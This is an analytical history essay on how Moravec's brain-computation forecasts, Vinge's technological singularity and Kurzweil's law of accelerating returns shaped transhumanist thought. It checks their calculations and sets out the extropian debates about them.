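# Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil: how the technological singularity entered transhumanism

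## Early transhumanism and Moravec's "Mind Children" (to 1992)

Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to overcome the limits of their biology, above all ageing, death and the fixed capacity of the brain. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits the word to the biologist Julian Huxley and traces the ambition through Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet, who wondered whether medicine might extend life without a fixed limit. The definition does not require thinking machines, and many of the groups Bostrom counts as forerunners were interested instead in cryonics (freezing the dead for later revival), longer lives or space settlement.

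The idea that machines might bring human history to a break came from mathematicians. In his 1958 memoir of his late friend, *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in any form people knew. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. The remark was about technology in general, and Ulam did not record how the change would happen.

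In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be, in the words Bostrom quotes, "the last invention that man need ever make". But an explosion would follow only if each generation of machines improved the next by enough, and soon enough, for progress to run away rather than level off. Good's definition doesn't establish that this would happen, or how powerful a computer the first such machine would need.

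Meanwhile, Max O'Connor, a British philosophy student who moved to California and took the name Max More, started the transhumanist magazine *Extropy* with a friend who signed himself T. O. Morrow. They coined the title to mean the opposite of entropy. According to *The Extropian Creed*, they printed 50 copies of the first issue, dated August/September 1988. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* dates their mailing list to 1991. The two founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Members of this circle called themselves extropians and combined transhumanism with libertarian politics. Bostrom thinks their mailing list may have mattered more than their conferences, because many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on it in the mid-1990s.

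In October 1988, within weeks of that first issue, Harvard University Press published *Mind Children* by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In the book, Moravec answered the question about computing power and gave a date.

### How much computing is a brain?

Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article he adapted from the book, set out the estimate in a form anyone can check. He started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Physiologists understood it better than any other major part of the nervous system, and roboticists had already written programs that do a similar job, picking out spots, lines and motion in television images. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports the result of one such computation roughly ten times a second. A program needs at least 100 computer instructions to produce one result. The retina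 therefore does the work of

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second,

about the speed of a Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the day.

Moravec needed a multiplier to scale his estimate from the retina to the whole brain. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but fills 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are unusually small. The multiplier would be 1,000 if every neuron does equal work, or 100,000 if every cubic millimetre does. Moravec took the geometric mean, 10,000, and arrived at 10^13 instructions per second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled scaling by neuron count, but that would have given 10^12, and in 1989 he had explicitly described the compromise.

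Moravec based his dates on a second calculation. He plotted the computing power that a dollar had bought since the start of the century and found that the cost of computing fell a thousandfold every twenty years. A typical desk computer fell short of the brain by a factor of about a million, or a thousand times a thousand, so it needed two twenty-year periods to catch up, which points to about 2029. The Cray 2 fell short by a factor of 10,000. He estimated "a little over twenty years" for supercomputers, but at his own rate a factor of 10,000 takes nearly twenty-seven years, or until about 2016, unless somebody pays for a bigger machine.

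Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, dropped the compromise and scaled by volume alone, which raised the total to 10^14. In an exchange with readers, he argued that one large neuron takes as much material and energy as two neurons half its size, so evolution should have maximized the computation per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. A single neuron with ten thousand connections might match fifty neurons with fifty connections each. His brain-to-retina volume ratio of 100,000 is a rough order of magnitude. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which puts its volume under 0.05 cubic centimetres and makes a 1,500-cubic-centimetre brain at least 30,000 times as large.

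Moravec checked his new figure for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of that figure. The two numbers agree only if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Moravec called that plausible but gave no independent evidence for it.

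Two regulars of the transhumanist mailing lists challenged Moravec's estimate. One of them, the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg, doubted that the retina, a flat and highly optimised tissue, was a good model for the densely connected cortex. He based his own estimate on cortical columns, groups of about 100 neurons. If each of 10^8 columns is linked to about one per cent of the others, there are 10^14 links, and at 100 signals a second they carry 10^16 events per second, a hundred times Moravec's total. Moravec granted that the retina is untypical and said his estimate could be too high or too low. A hundredfold error would have little effect on his forecast, because he believed in 1998 that computer performance was doubling every year, and at that pace the date moves by less than seven years.

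The other critic, Hanson (1998), raised a harder question in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. He noted that Moravec's examples of progress keeping step with hardware (chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting recognition) came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing speed was the obstacle there. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knows about the world. If they were right, faster machines gave no particular reason to expect progress on those problems. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", and when Hanson pushed, he conceded that with enough hardware other bottlenecks would appear. His estimate therefore predicts when sufficiently powerful hardware will exist, but it predicts when a machine will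 have a mind only if someone also finds a way to give the machine the knowledge it needs.

### Robots that learn

In 1989 Moravec proposed developing intelligent machines by retracing animal evolution with robots, adding one ability at a time to machines that must see and move in the real world. He thought this would be faster than either of the two established approaches to AI. Neural networks, which imitate the wiring of nervous systems, seemed to him best at the kind of learning tasks slugs can manage. Programs that imitate conscious reasoning could prove theorems and diagnose disease but had no common sense, so a medical program given a description of a broken car would probably prescribe an antibiotic.

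The first step was a general-purpose robot, which Moravec expected around 2000. His design combined technology that laboratories already had: a Japanese base with five wheels on telescoping legs that could climb stairs, a three-fingered hand, and a program that picked known objects out of a jumble. He expected factories to buy the robot first. Later it would cost less than a small car, and households would run software on it to clean bathrooms or cook.

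Moravec next proposed a way for the robot to learn. Any part of it could signal success, such as a full battery, or trouble, such as an imminent collision. A program would keep statistics on the circumstances that preceded each signal, and issue a weaker signal of the same kind when similar circumstances returned. Because the program would also record what preceded these weaker signals, the robot would learn to avoid earlier and earlier steps leading to an accident. Moravec recognized that unless the signals faded as the chain lengthened, the robot would develop phobias from trouble signals and addictions from success signals.

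A robot that learns only from real accidents learns slowly and may be destroyed in the process. Moravec therefore wanted robots to have, by about 2020, a simulator of the everyday world stocked with general knowledge, such as what people keep on kitchen counters and what happens when someone turns a tap. The robot could rehearse the next day's work in it while idle, and a simulated fall down the stairs would teach the same caution as a real one. He expected the conventional AI industry to be selling "superb intellectual capabilities" by around 2030, and combining these with the robot's instincts and imagination would complete the machine.

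### Moving a mind out of its brain

Moravec did not want to spend a long life listening to such machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. He considered milder remedies but rejected them. Genetically engineered humans would still be made of protein, which survives only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, and would still think with neurons that switch fewer than a thousand times a second. Transplanting a human brain into a robot body would leave the brain's own limits in place. He proposed instead to move the mind out of the brain. He called this transmigration, and it is now usually called mind uploading.

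Moravec imagines a patient lying awake in an operating room, beside a computer that could run a human mind but has no program yet. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and detect the pulses between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a general understanding of how brains are built to write a program that models this layer. The program runs on a small part of the computer and receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly.

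The patient then gets a button. While he presses it, electrodes override the tissue and feed the simulation's outputs to the rest of the brain. If he notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the idle cells and repeats the process on the next layer until the skull is empty. The surgeon withdraws the hand, the abandoned body dies, and after a moment of darkness the patient opens his eyes in a new body in the style he chose. He can now run a thousand times faster, travel as a laser beam and leave copies of himself in safe places.

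Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, had already told the story with clumps of about 100 neurons instead of layers. He also offered other methods, including a single high-resolution scan without surgery. He took one of these methods from *True Names*, Vernor Vinge's novel in which an old woman with advancing senility writes programs to replace each faculty as she loses it.

The button does not prove that the patient's experience is unchanged. A simulation that reproduces the tissue's outputs will also reproduce his report that nothing has changed, since the report is one of those outputs, even if his experience has faded. That doubt concerns whether a computer can be conscious at all. Moravec gave more attention to the objection that even a machine that thinks and feels may be somebody else. He stated it fairly. However good the copying, the result is a new person who wrongly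 believes himself to be the old one, and if the process destroys the original, "then I have been killed."

Moravec replied that the objector has the wrong idea of what a person is. On the view he called body identity, a person is a particular piece of matter and lasts as long as that matter does. He instead held a view he called pattern identity, which defines a person as the pattern and process going on in the head and body. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," he wrote. "The rest is mere jelly." He compared a person to a sentence such as "I am not jelly", which may appear in thousands of copies of a book but is still one message, and survives as long as any copy does.

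Moravec held that if a machine scanned and dissolved a traveller and two receivers each built a duplicate, both duplicates would at first be the traveller. Destroying one immediately would kill nobody. After a year they would be two different people, and killing either would be murder. The loss would grow gradually in between, so a recent backup would save most, though not quite all, of someone who died in an accident.

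The argument depends heavily on the comparison with a sentence, which critics should question. Nobody minds which copy of a sentence survives, because nothing is at stake for any particular copy. But a person facing the scanner wants to know whether he will wake up. Telling him that his pattern will wake up answers the question only if he already accepts pattern identity. Moravec attributed the remaining fear to an "evolutionary hangover" from a past in which everyone had only one copy. That may well be where the fear comes from, but evolution would have given people the same fear whether or not copying preserves them, so the fear's origin cannot show that it is mistaken.

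Transhumanists never agreed on whether uploading preserves the person. Walker (2011) argued in *Personal Identity and Uploading* that uploading raises no harder puzzle about identity than the cases of bodily transfer that philosophers had long discussed. The New Atlantis reported that Patrick Hopkins, a transhumanist philosopher, concluded that uploading would not preserve the person and that its defenders were treating the mind as a soul under another name. Hopkins thought they did so unwittingly, but Moravec acknowledged that pattern identity has "clear dualistic implications" and put "dualism" in his title.

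### The extropians' reading

Max More was already interested in these questions when *Mind Children* came out in 1988. The year before, as Max O'Connor, he had published an article on identity under duplication in the magazine *Cryonics*, and he later did doctoral work on personal identity. He reviewed Moravec's book in the second issue of *Extropy*, according to the contents list in Reboil's *Extropy*. Moravec then contributed an article on time travel and computing to issue 9, which also announced the Extropy Institute, and "Pigs in Cyberspace" to issue 10. Uploading became one of the magazine's regular subjects. Issues 9 and 11 each carried an article on uploading consciousness, and issue 13 carried Hanson's "If Uploads Come First".

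Moravec gave the keynote address, "The Age of Robots", at the Extropy Institute's first conference, held in Sunnyvale, California, according to the programme in the institute's *Conferences & Summits*. The conference ran from 30 April to 1 May 1994, according to *PARTY*, an invitation that Whitaker (1994) sent to the mailing lists the day before it began. By then Vinge had used Moravec's hardware estimate in his own argument.

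John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's former adviser, read the manuscript for Harvard University Press. In his report, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he recommended publication but called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate" and asked Moravec to be franker about his wishful thinking.

### How the forecasts fared

Moravec had been predicting human-level machines since the 1970s, and in 2004 he described how his predicted dates had changed. The table lists his 1970s predictions as he recalled them, alongside those in the texts from 1989 and 1998.

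| Date of forecast | Instructions per second for a brain | Machine he had in mind | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme | Mid-1980s |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| 1989 | 10^13 | A supercomputer, then a personal computer | Soon after 2009, then about 2029 |
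| 1998 | 10^14 | A personal computer | Before 2030 |

Over the first fifteen years of Moravec's forecasts, his date for a large machine to match the human brain slipped by about twenty-five years. This was partly because his estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold, but mostly because he had misjudged what people would pay for. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) calculated that the standard AI computer was 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision. He thought engineers could close a millionfold gap in ten years, but nobody funded the attempt. From 1960 to 1990, AI laboratories used machines that ran about a million instructions per second, because as prices fell they bought cheaper computers for more groups. Once Moravec stopped assuming a crash programme and followed the price of ordinary computers, his date stayed near 2030, even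 when he raised his estimate for the brain tenfold again.

Moravec noted that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about six million dollars, into a supercomputer that ran more than 10^13 operations per second. This met his 1989 figure after fifteen years, when he had allowed a little over twenty. The machine did not produce a mind, which is roughly what one would expect from Hanson's objection, though Moravec could fairly reply that he had raised his figure by then and that no roboticist had access to the machine. The date he forecast for personal computers is still a few years away.

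Moravec's predictions about robots were much less accurate, and the general-purpose robot he predicted for 2000 did not appear. In a 1992 speech, which Asbahr (1992) posted online as *Hans Moravec's Speech*, he still hoped for practical robots "that can at least clean" within the decade. By 2004 he was pointing to self-navigating vehicles that, on his own scale, had the brainpower of a guppy.

Moravec was also only partly right about the order in which machines would acquire human abilities. In 1998 he pictured those abilities as a landscape and computing power as a rising flood. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. This implied that machines would master mathematics before housework, and they have. But he also put conversation on the peaks, and expected machines to talk well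 on any subject only once they had mastered the other hardest skills. Language models became fluent before that, and they learned common knowledge from text, without a robot body or a gradual progression through animal learning. They are also neural networks, an approach he had compared to slugs, although he had allowed that either school could solve the whole problem given enough time.

Moravec made a better guess about method in 1998, when he expected large computers at the factory to do the training and makers to then copy the results into any number of smaller machines. Companies now produce and distribute language models this way. Machines have also made some progress on the skills he thought would be hardest for them. *A conversation with Max More* lists self-driving cars and AI help with mathematical proofs among the achievements that Prisco and More both acknowledge. Most households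 still cannot buy a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and recognize what the taps are for, which Moravec expected by about 2020.

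## Vinge's 1993 essay and the transhumanists' reply

Moravec estimated when computers would match the brain in processing power. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, was more interested in what would happen once machines were smarter than people. He recalled in 2001 that the idea came to him on a panel in 1982. He thought that soon after anyone built a machine as intelligent as a person, new ideas would no longer come from people, and the results would be "in some sense unknowable". He called this the technological singularity.

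The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* gives that recollection along with the central passage of a column Vinge wrote for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the column, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. As evidence, he wrote that his fellow science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

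### The argument of 1993

Ten years later, Vinge (1993) expanded the column into a full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Von Neumann seemed to Vinge to have been thinking of ordinary progress, but Vinge considered the creation of superhuman minds essential to the singularity. He saw four ways such minds could arise. Engineers might build a computer that is awake and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network and its users might wake up as a single mind. A person and a computer might become so closely connected that together they count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

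Vinge based his date on hardware, because the first three routes depend on better computers and computers had improved steadily for decades. In his abstract, he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. A friend pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

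Vinge's range leaves little time to develop the software. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. He also expected many false starts with the software, so that self-aware machines would appear only after hardware had become "substantially more powerful" than a brain. If hardware matched the brain only around 2032, the singularity would come well after 2030.

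Vinge argued that progress would speed up once smarter-than-human intelligence drove it. Natural selection tests an adaptation only as animals live or die with it, whereas people can simulate the outcome in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations much faster than a brain would outpace people in the same way. It could also design more intelligent machines, each sooner than the last, a process I. J. Good had called an intelligence explosion.

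Vinge thus gave a reason to expect the generations to follow one another quickly, which Good's definition lacks. But his reason is an analogy, and imagining an outcome saves time only if the imagined outcome is reliable enough that engineers don't have to wait for a real chip to check it.

Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it, even if every government deeply feared the result. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. Competition explains why no government would want to stop alone, but Vinge did not consider whether governments that shared a fear might agree to stop together and inspect one another. He also argued that people could not reliably confine a superhuman mind.

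Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. Moravec's uploaded patient, who thinks a thousand times faster, would be superhuman in this sense. Strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind. Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of it would produce any human insight. Superintelligence is an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field, and he thought most speculation about it described only the weak kind.

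### Joining people to machines

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification, his term for reaching superhuman intelligence by joining people to computers and networks, would be a safer route. He thought it was already under way, since a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also thought it should be easier than building a mind from nothing, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

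Vinge proposed practical projects, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Implants would be harder, though even a 100-bit-per-second link to the brain would help stroke victims who otherwise have to communicate through menus. Tapping the optic nerve might provide a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision.

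Vinge reviewed these projects but could not say that they were safer. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have also led people to treat competition as deadly, so a mind designed from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced human. This conclusion was awkward for transhumanists because amplification is the route by which people themselves become the superior beings.

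Vinge was troubled even by the best outcome, in which people become their own successors and live indefinitely. After a few thousand years, a mind of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop", so an immortal would have to keep growing. Vinge asked what fellow feeling the eventual being could have for the person it started as. Moravec's pattern identity doesn't settle this, because the pattern itself would change almost beyond recognition.

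Strongly superhuman minds would also exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and might copy and merge parts of themselves. Vinge thought the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, which he said assumes isolated, unchanging minds with limited communication between them. He still expected some ethics to apply, and offered as an early glimpse of them a rule he remembered from Good, that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you.

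### Fast, slow or never

Vinge allowed in 1993 that the singularity might never happen. In that case, he expected hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. Hardware kept improving, and Vinge (2010) noted in a talk that computers had reached petaflops, or 10^15 operations per second, and still seemed to be on Moravec's curve.

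In 2003 Vinge added notes to the essay, which Max More and Natasha Vita-More later reprinted in an anthology as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). He now thought the strongest argument against the singularity was that people might build powerful enough hardware but never learn to organise it into a superhuman mind. He summed this up in a half-joking rule, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which states that the greatest possible effectiveness of software rises only in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's power. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

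To see what this means, let E be the effectiveness of the software and H the speed of the hardware in instructions per second:

E = k × log₁₀ H

A computer running a million instructions per second has E = 6k. If hardware improves a thousandfold every twenty years, as Moravec estimated in 1989, it becomes a million times faster in forty years, reaching 10^12 instructions per second. E then reaches 12k, which means the software is twice as good. Doubling E again, to 24k, requires hardware another trillion times faster, which takes eighty more years.

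Vinge had already used the rule in 1998, when he admitted that he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software. The rule does not by itself exclude a runaway. If better software speeds up hardware design, so that the percentage growth rate of H is proportional to E, then E grows exponentially. Progress stays slow under the rule only if software contributes little to designing the next computers.

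The 2003 notes also describe two speeds at which the singularity might arrive. In a hard takeoff, the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, or roughly two weeks. In a soft takeoff, it takes decades, perhaps more than a century. Vinge thought a soft takeoff would leave time for planning and experiment, while a hard one would be very difficult to plan for. The worst case he could imagine was an arms race in which two states surrendered all human judgment in the last hours. He had used both terms in 1998, when he hoped for a soft takeoff but thought a very hard one was the most likely outcome. He thought the second most likely outcome was that people would fail to manage complex software and no singularity would occur.

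### The extropians' debate

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone could then join the discussion on the extropians' mailing list for two weeks in September 1998. Hanson had invited Good and Moravec too, but neither contributed.

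Part of the difficulty was that "singularity" had several meanings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that Vinge had run together: that progress becomes suddenly and enormously fast, that superintelligence arrives, and that nobody can predict what comes afterwards. Any of these could be true without the others. Anders Sandberg had found transhumanists using the word in three ways: for a transformation into something beyond the human, for a horizon past which prediction fails, and for the moment when progress is fastest and begins to slow. According to the Transhuman Page's *The Singularity*, the extropians' own list of frequently asked questions defined it as the moment of fastest progress. Vinge answered in 1998 that a prediction horizon was part of what he meant, and that he had never claimed anything would become infinite. The confusion later grew, and *An overview of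 models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) listed nine meanings.

Hanson objected most strongly to the claim that the future would be unknowable. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted in Elon University's archive of predictions, Vinge had said that things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point". Hanson complained that the word had become a mental block that kept intelligent people from thinking further, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who discouraged others from trying. He also rejected the comparison of people facing posthumans (descendants or creations of humanity whose abilities far exceed those of humans) to goldfish facing people. He argued that people, unlike goldfish, can reason abstractly about minds in general, including minds more capable than their own. Bostrom added that if nothing about the outcome could be known, nobody would have a reason to try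 to bring it about in a desirable way.

These objections succeed against the strong claim. Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, though his intuition still favoured unknowability, and he restated his position as a forecast that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He had even come to find it plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be little deeper than a person's, with extraordinarily good intuition behind it. The new wording is much easier to defend, but it no longer implies a point at which every older model of the future fails. Vinge (2007) did not keep to it in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, where he said events after the singularity were as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm". This has the same weakness as the goldfish comparison, since a flatworm cannot imagine anything.

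Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted the milder wording but questioned the timing. He thought most thoughtful people would grant that superhuman machines may appear within a billion years and transform the world. Vinge expected the machines within decades and the transformation within a few years after that, but he supported this only with the comparison with natural selection. Hanson took the comparison to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking speed up, and he doubted this for two reasons. Progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much change in the rate of progress.

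These examples show that processor speed alone does not set the pace. But computers did very little of the thinking in 1998, so the examples don't show what would happen if computers took it over. Hanson was still right that Vinge hadn't argued for the timing. By the end of the discussion, Hanson had concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that superhumans would bring big changes.

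Max More questioned a different step. He did not doubt that someone would eventually build human-level AI, but he saw no reason for superintelligence to follow quickly. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not used it to make anyone much smarter. A very fast mind would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and organisations. He expected a surge in progress, but no discontinuity. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called More's doubt about superintelligence the best objection anyone had raised, but replied that an AI able to understand its own design could improve itself rapidly.

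The disagreement comes down to how much each advance helps with the next, and one of the growth models in Sandberg's survey makes this precise. Suppose knowledge X grows at the rate

dX/dt = gX^φ

and starts out growing at 5 per cent a year. If φ = 1, growth stays at 5 per cent and knowledge multiplies by about 2.7 in twenty years. If φ = ½, because discoveries become harder to make, it multiplies by only 2.25. If φ = 2, it becomes infinite in year twenty. Real growth would hit some limit first, but Sandberg notes that such a model can still describe growth accurately until then.

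A runaway of Vinge's kind needs φ above 1. More's delays would keep it low, but nobody in the debate had measured it. More therefore showed that superintelligence need not follow quickly from human-level AI, but he could not show that it would follow slowly. His comparison with human scientists also has a weakness, because a company can copy a trained program but not a trained scientist. Sandberg concluded that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once minds can be copied.

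### Signs of an approaching singularity

Vinge told his readers what to watch for as the singularity approached. In 2010 he kept the date range he had given in 1993. As of December 2026, a little over four years of that range remain.

One symptom Vinge described was that automation would replace higher and higher levels of work. In 1998 he tightened the test to require lasting technological unemployment, not just jobs moving to new sectors. He expected an ever smaller elite to do the truly productive work. A fall in white-collar employment would not meet this stricter test if the people affected found work elsewhere, and it could have causes other than automation.

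Another symptom would be that the most effective research organisations were no longer desperately short of scientists and engineers. Vinge's argument requires machines to help design their successors, and an end to the shortage would be a sign that they were doing so. But it would not show how much faster AI was improving as a result, the link Hanson found missing in 1998.

Vinge thought the way people built large software systems would be an especially powerful clue. If programmers kept to deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint, but if they turned to unpredictable methods modelled on biology, the singularity was probably coming. Programmers have turned to such methods with neural networks, which underlie today's leading AI systems and which engineers train instead of specifying step by step. By Vinge's test, this counts in favour of his forecast. It does not refute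 Murphy's Counterpoint, because that rule concerns how much software gains from better hardware, regardless of how people build the software.

Vinge did not list mathematical discoveries, but they are relevant to his 2010 description of the singularity, in which the new minds surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". Machines already help with proofs, as More now acknowledges. But the delays More describes matter least in mathematics, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it.

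Hanson had suggested measuring progress by economic growth, which would clearly show a takeoff that had already transformed the economy. Steady growth would be weak evidence about whether a takeoff will begin by 2030, because a hard takeoff would be over in about two weeks and annual statistics might give no warning of it. The early years of a soft takeoff could look much like 2026, and so could a period of rapid progress that later levels off.

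## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the date 2045 (1999 to 2026)

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on machines that recognise text and speech, began collecting data on technology around 1980. He recalled in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) that he wanted to time his own inventions, because most inventions fail when their timing is wrong. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he drew from the data what he called the law of accelerating returns, that technology improves exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next. He restated the law in a 2001 essay and again in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he dated the singularity to 2045.

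### A series of S-curves

Kurzweil granted that any particular technology eventually reaches a limit. Its progress follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then flattening near that limit. Kurzweil (2020), in *Celebrating*, a set of essays for the 2005 book's fifteenth anniversary, gave the example of vacuum tubes. Engineers shrank them through the 1950s until they could make them no smaller and still hold a vacuum. By then transistors were already selling in portable radios. As one technology stalls, investors put more money into its possible replacements, and one of these begins a new S-curve, so the series as a whole keeps rising exponentially.

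His main evidence was the price of computing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how much computing speed $1,000 had bought in 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. The machines used, in succession, electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his points curved upwards. The speed that $1,000 bought doubled every three years before 1950, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and every year by 2001. He expected flat chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

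Kurzweil also estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. That total results from applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years.

Michael Bess argued in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, that nobody can sustain growth like this in practice. He pointed to Kurzweil's claim that people would make twenty years' worth of progress in fourteen years and then another twenty in seven, and thought that continuing the sequence soon led to absurdity. If each interval were half the last, progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate doubled every decade, progress would remain finite at any date. The next interval would be about four and a half years, and later ones would keep shrinking without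 reaching zero.

Physical limits are a more serious problem, as rabbits that reach a new continent multiply exponentially only until they run short of food. Kurzweil replied that technology draws on its own growing stock of tools and on human ingenuity, and that computing would not approach the limits of matter and energy this century. He may be right about computing, but four past changes of technology do not guarantee that a fifth will arrive on time.

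In 2001 Kurzweil applied the law to all technology. By 2010 he had limited it to information technologies. When critics asked about eight-bladed razors, he replied that shavers were not yet an information technology. He explained that information technologies have a lot of room to improve because computing, storing or sending a bit takes almost no physical resources. The restriction is sensible, but his singularity also requires advances in medicine and in robots the size of blood cells. He argued that medicine had become an information technology once scientists could read the genome. Yet cheaper sequencing does not shorten the time it takes to find out whether a treatment makes patients live longer.

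### The model and a mistake in it

Kurzweil's model starts with two quantities. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially at a constant rate. This is the φ = 1 case of the growth model in Sandberg's survey.

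Kurzweil's data showed the rate itself rising, and he attributed this to spending. He let N, the amount people spend on computing, grow exponentially too:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

If W₀ is the knowledge at time zero, the solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. But the 2001 essay, in the version that circulates online, has a different solution, of the form

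W = A(B^(at))^(bt)

Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so this equals A × B^(abt²), and its growth rate rises only in proportion to time. If the growth rate doubles between year 10 and year 20, it doubles again by year 30 in a double exponential, but not until year 40 in the printed formula.

Kurzweil gave the correct form, apart from a constant factor, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book. The mistake doesn't affect his dates, because he took them from a curve that he fitted directly to the price data:

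S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Here S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The curve is a true double exponential and reaches 10^16, Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain, in 2023.

The assumption that computing power is proportional to knowledge matters more, and Kurzweil did not measure it. He called it conservative because separate innovations multiply one another's effects. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had already tried several versions with the same variables. If every addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed and computers do all the research, progress becomes infinite at a definite date. The same happens if computer speed equals the square of knowledge (V = W²). Moravec thought the assumption that each addition multiplies speed was "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes older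 knowledge obsolete.

Kurzweil knew that some equations of this kind become infinite. He rejected them because infinite knowledge seemed impossible with finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential fitted the data. He therefore used "singularity" to mean growth so steep that it would look like a break in history to people without enhanced minds.

### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil had to choose a threshold to name a year for the singularity, because exponential growth does not become infinite at a particular date, as growth under some equations does. He wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable. But the position of the knee depends on the scale of the chart, and an identical bend appears wherever the plot ends.

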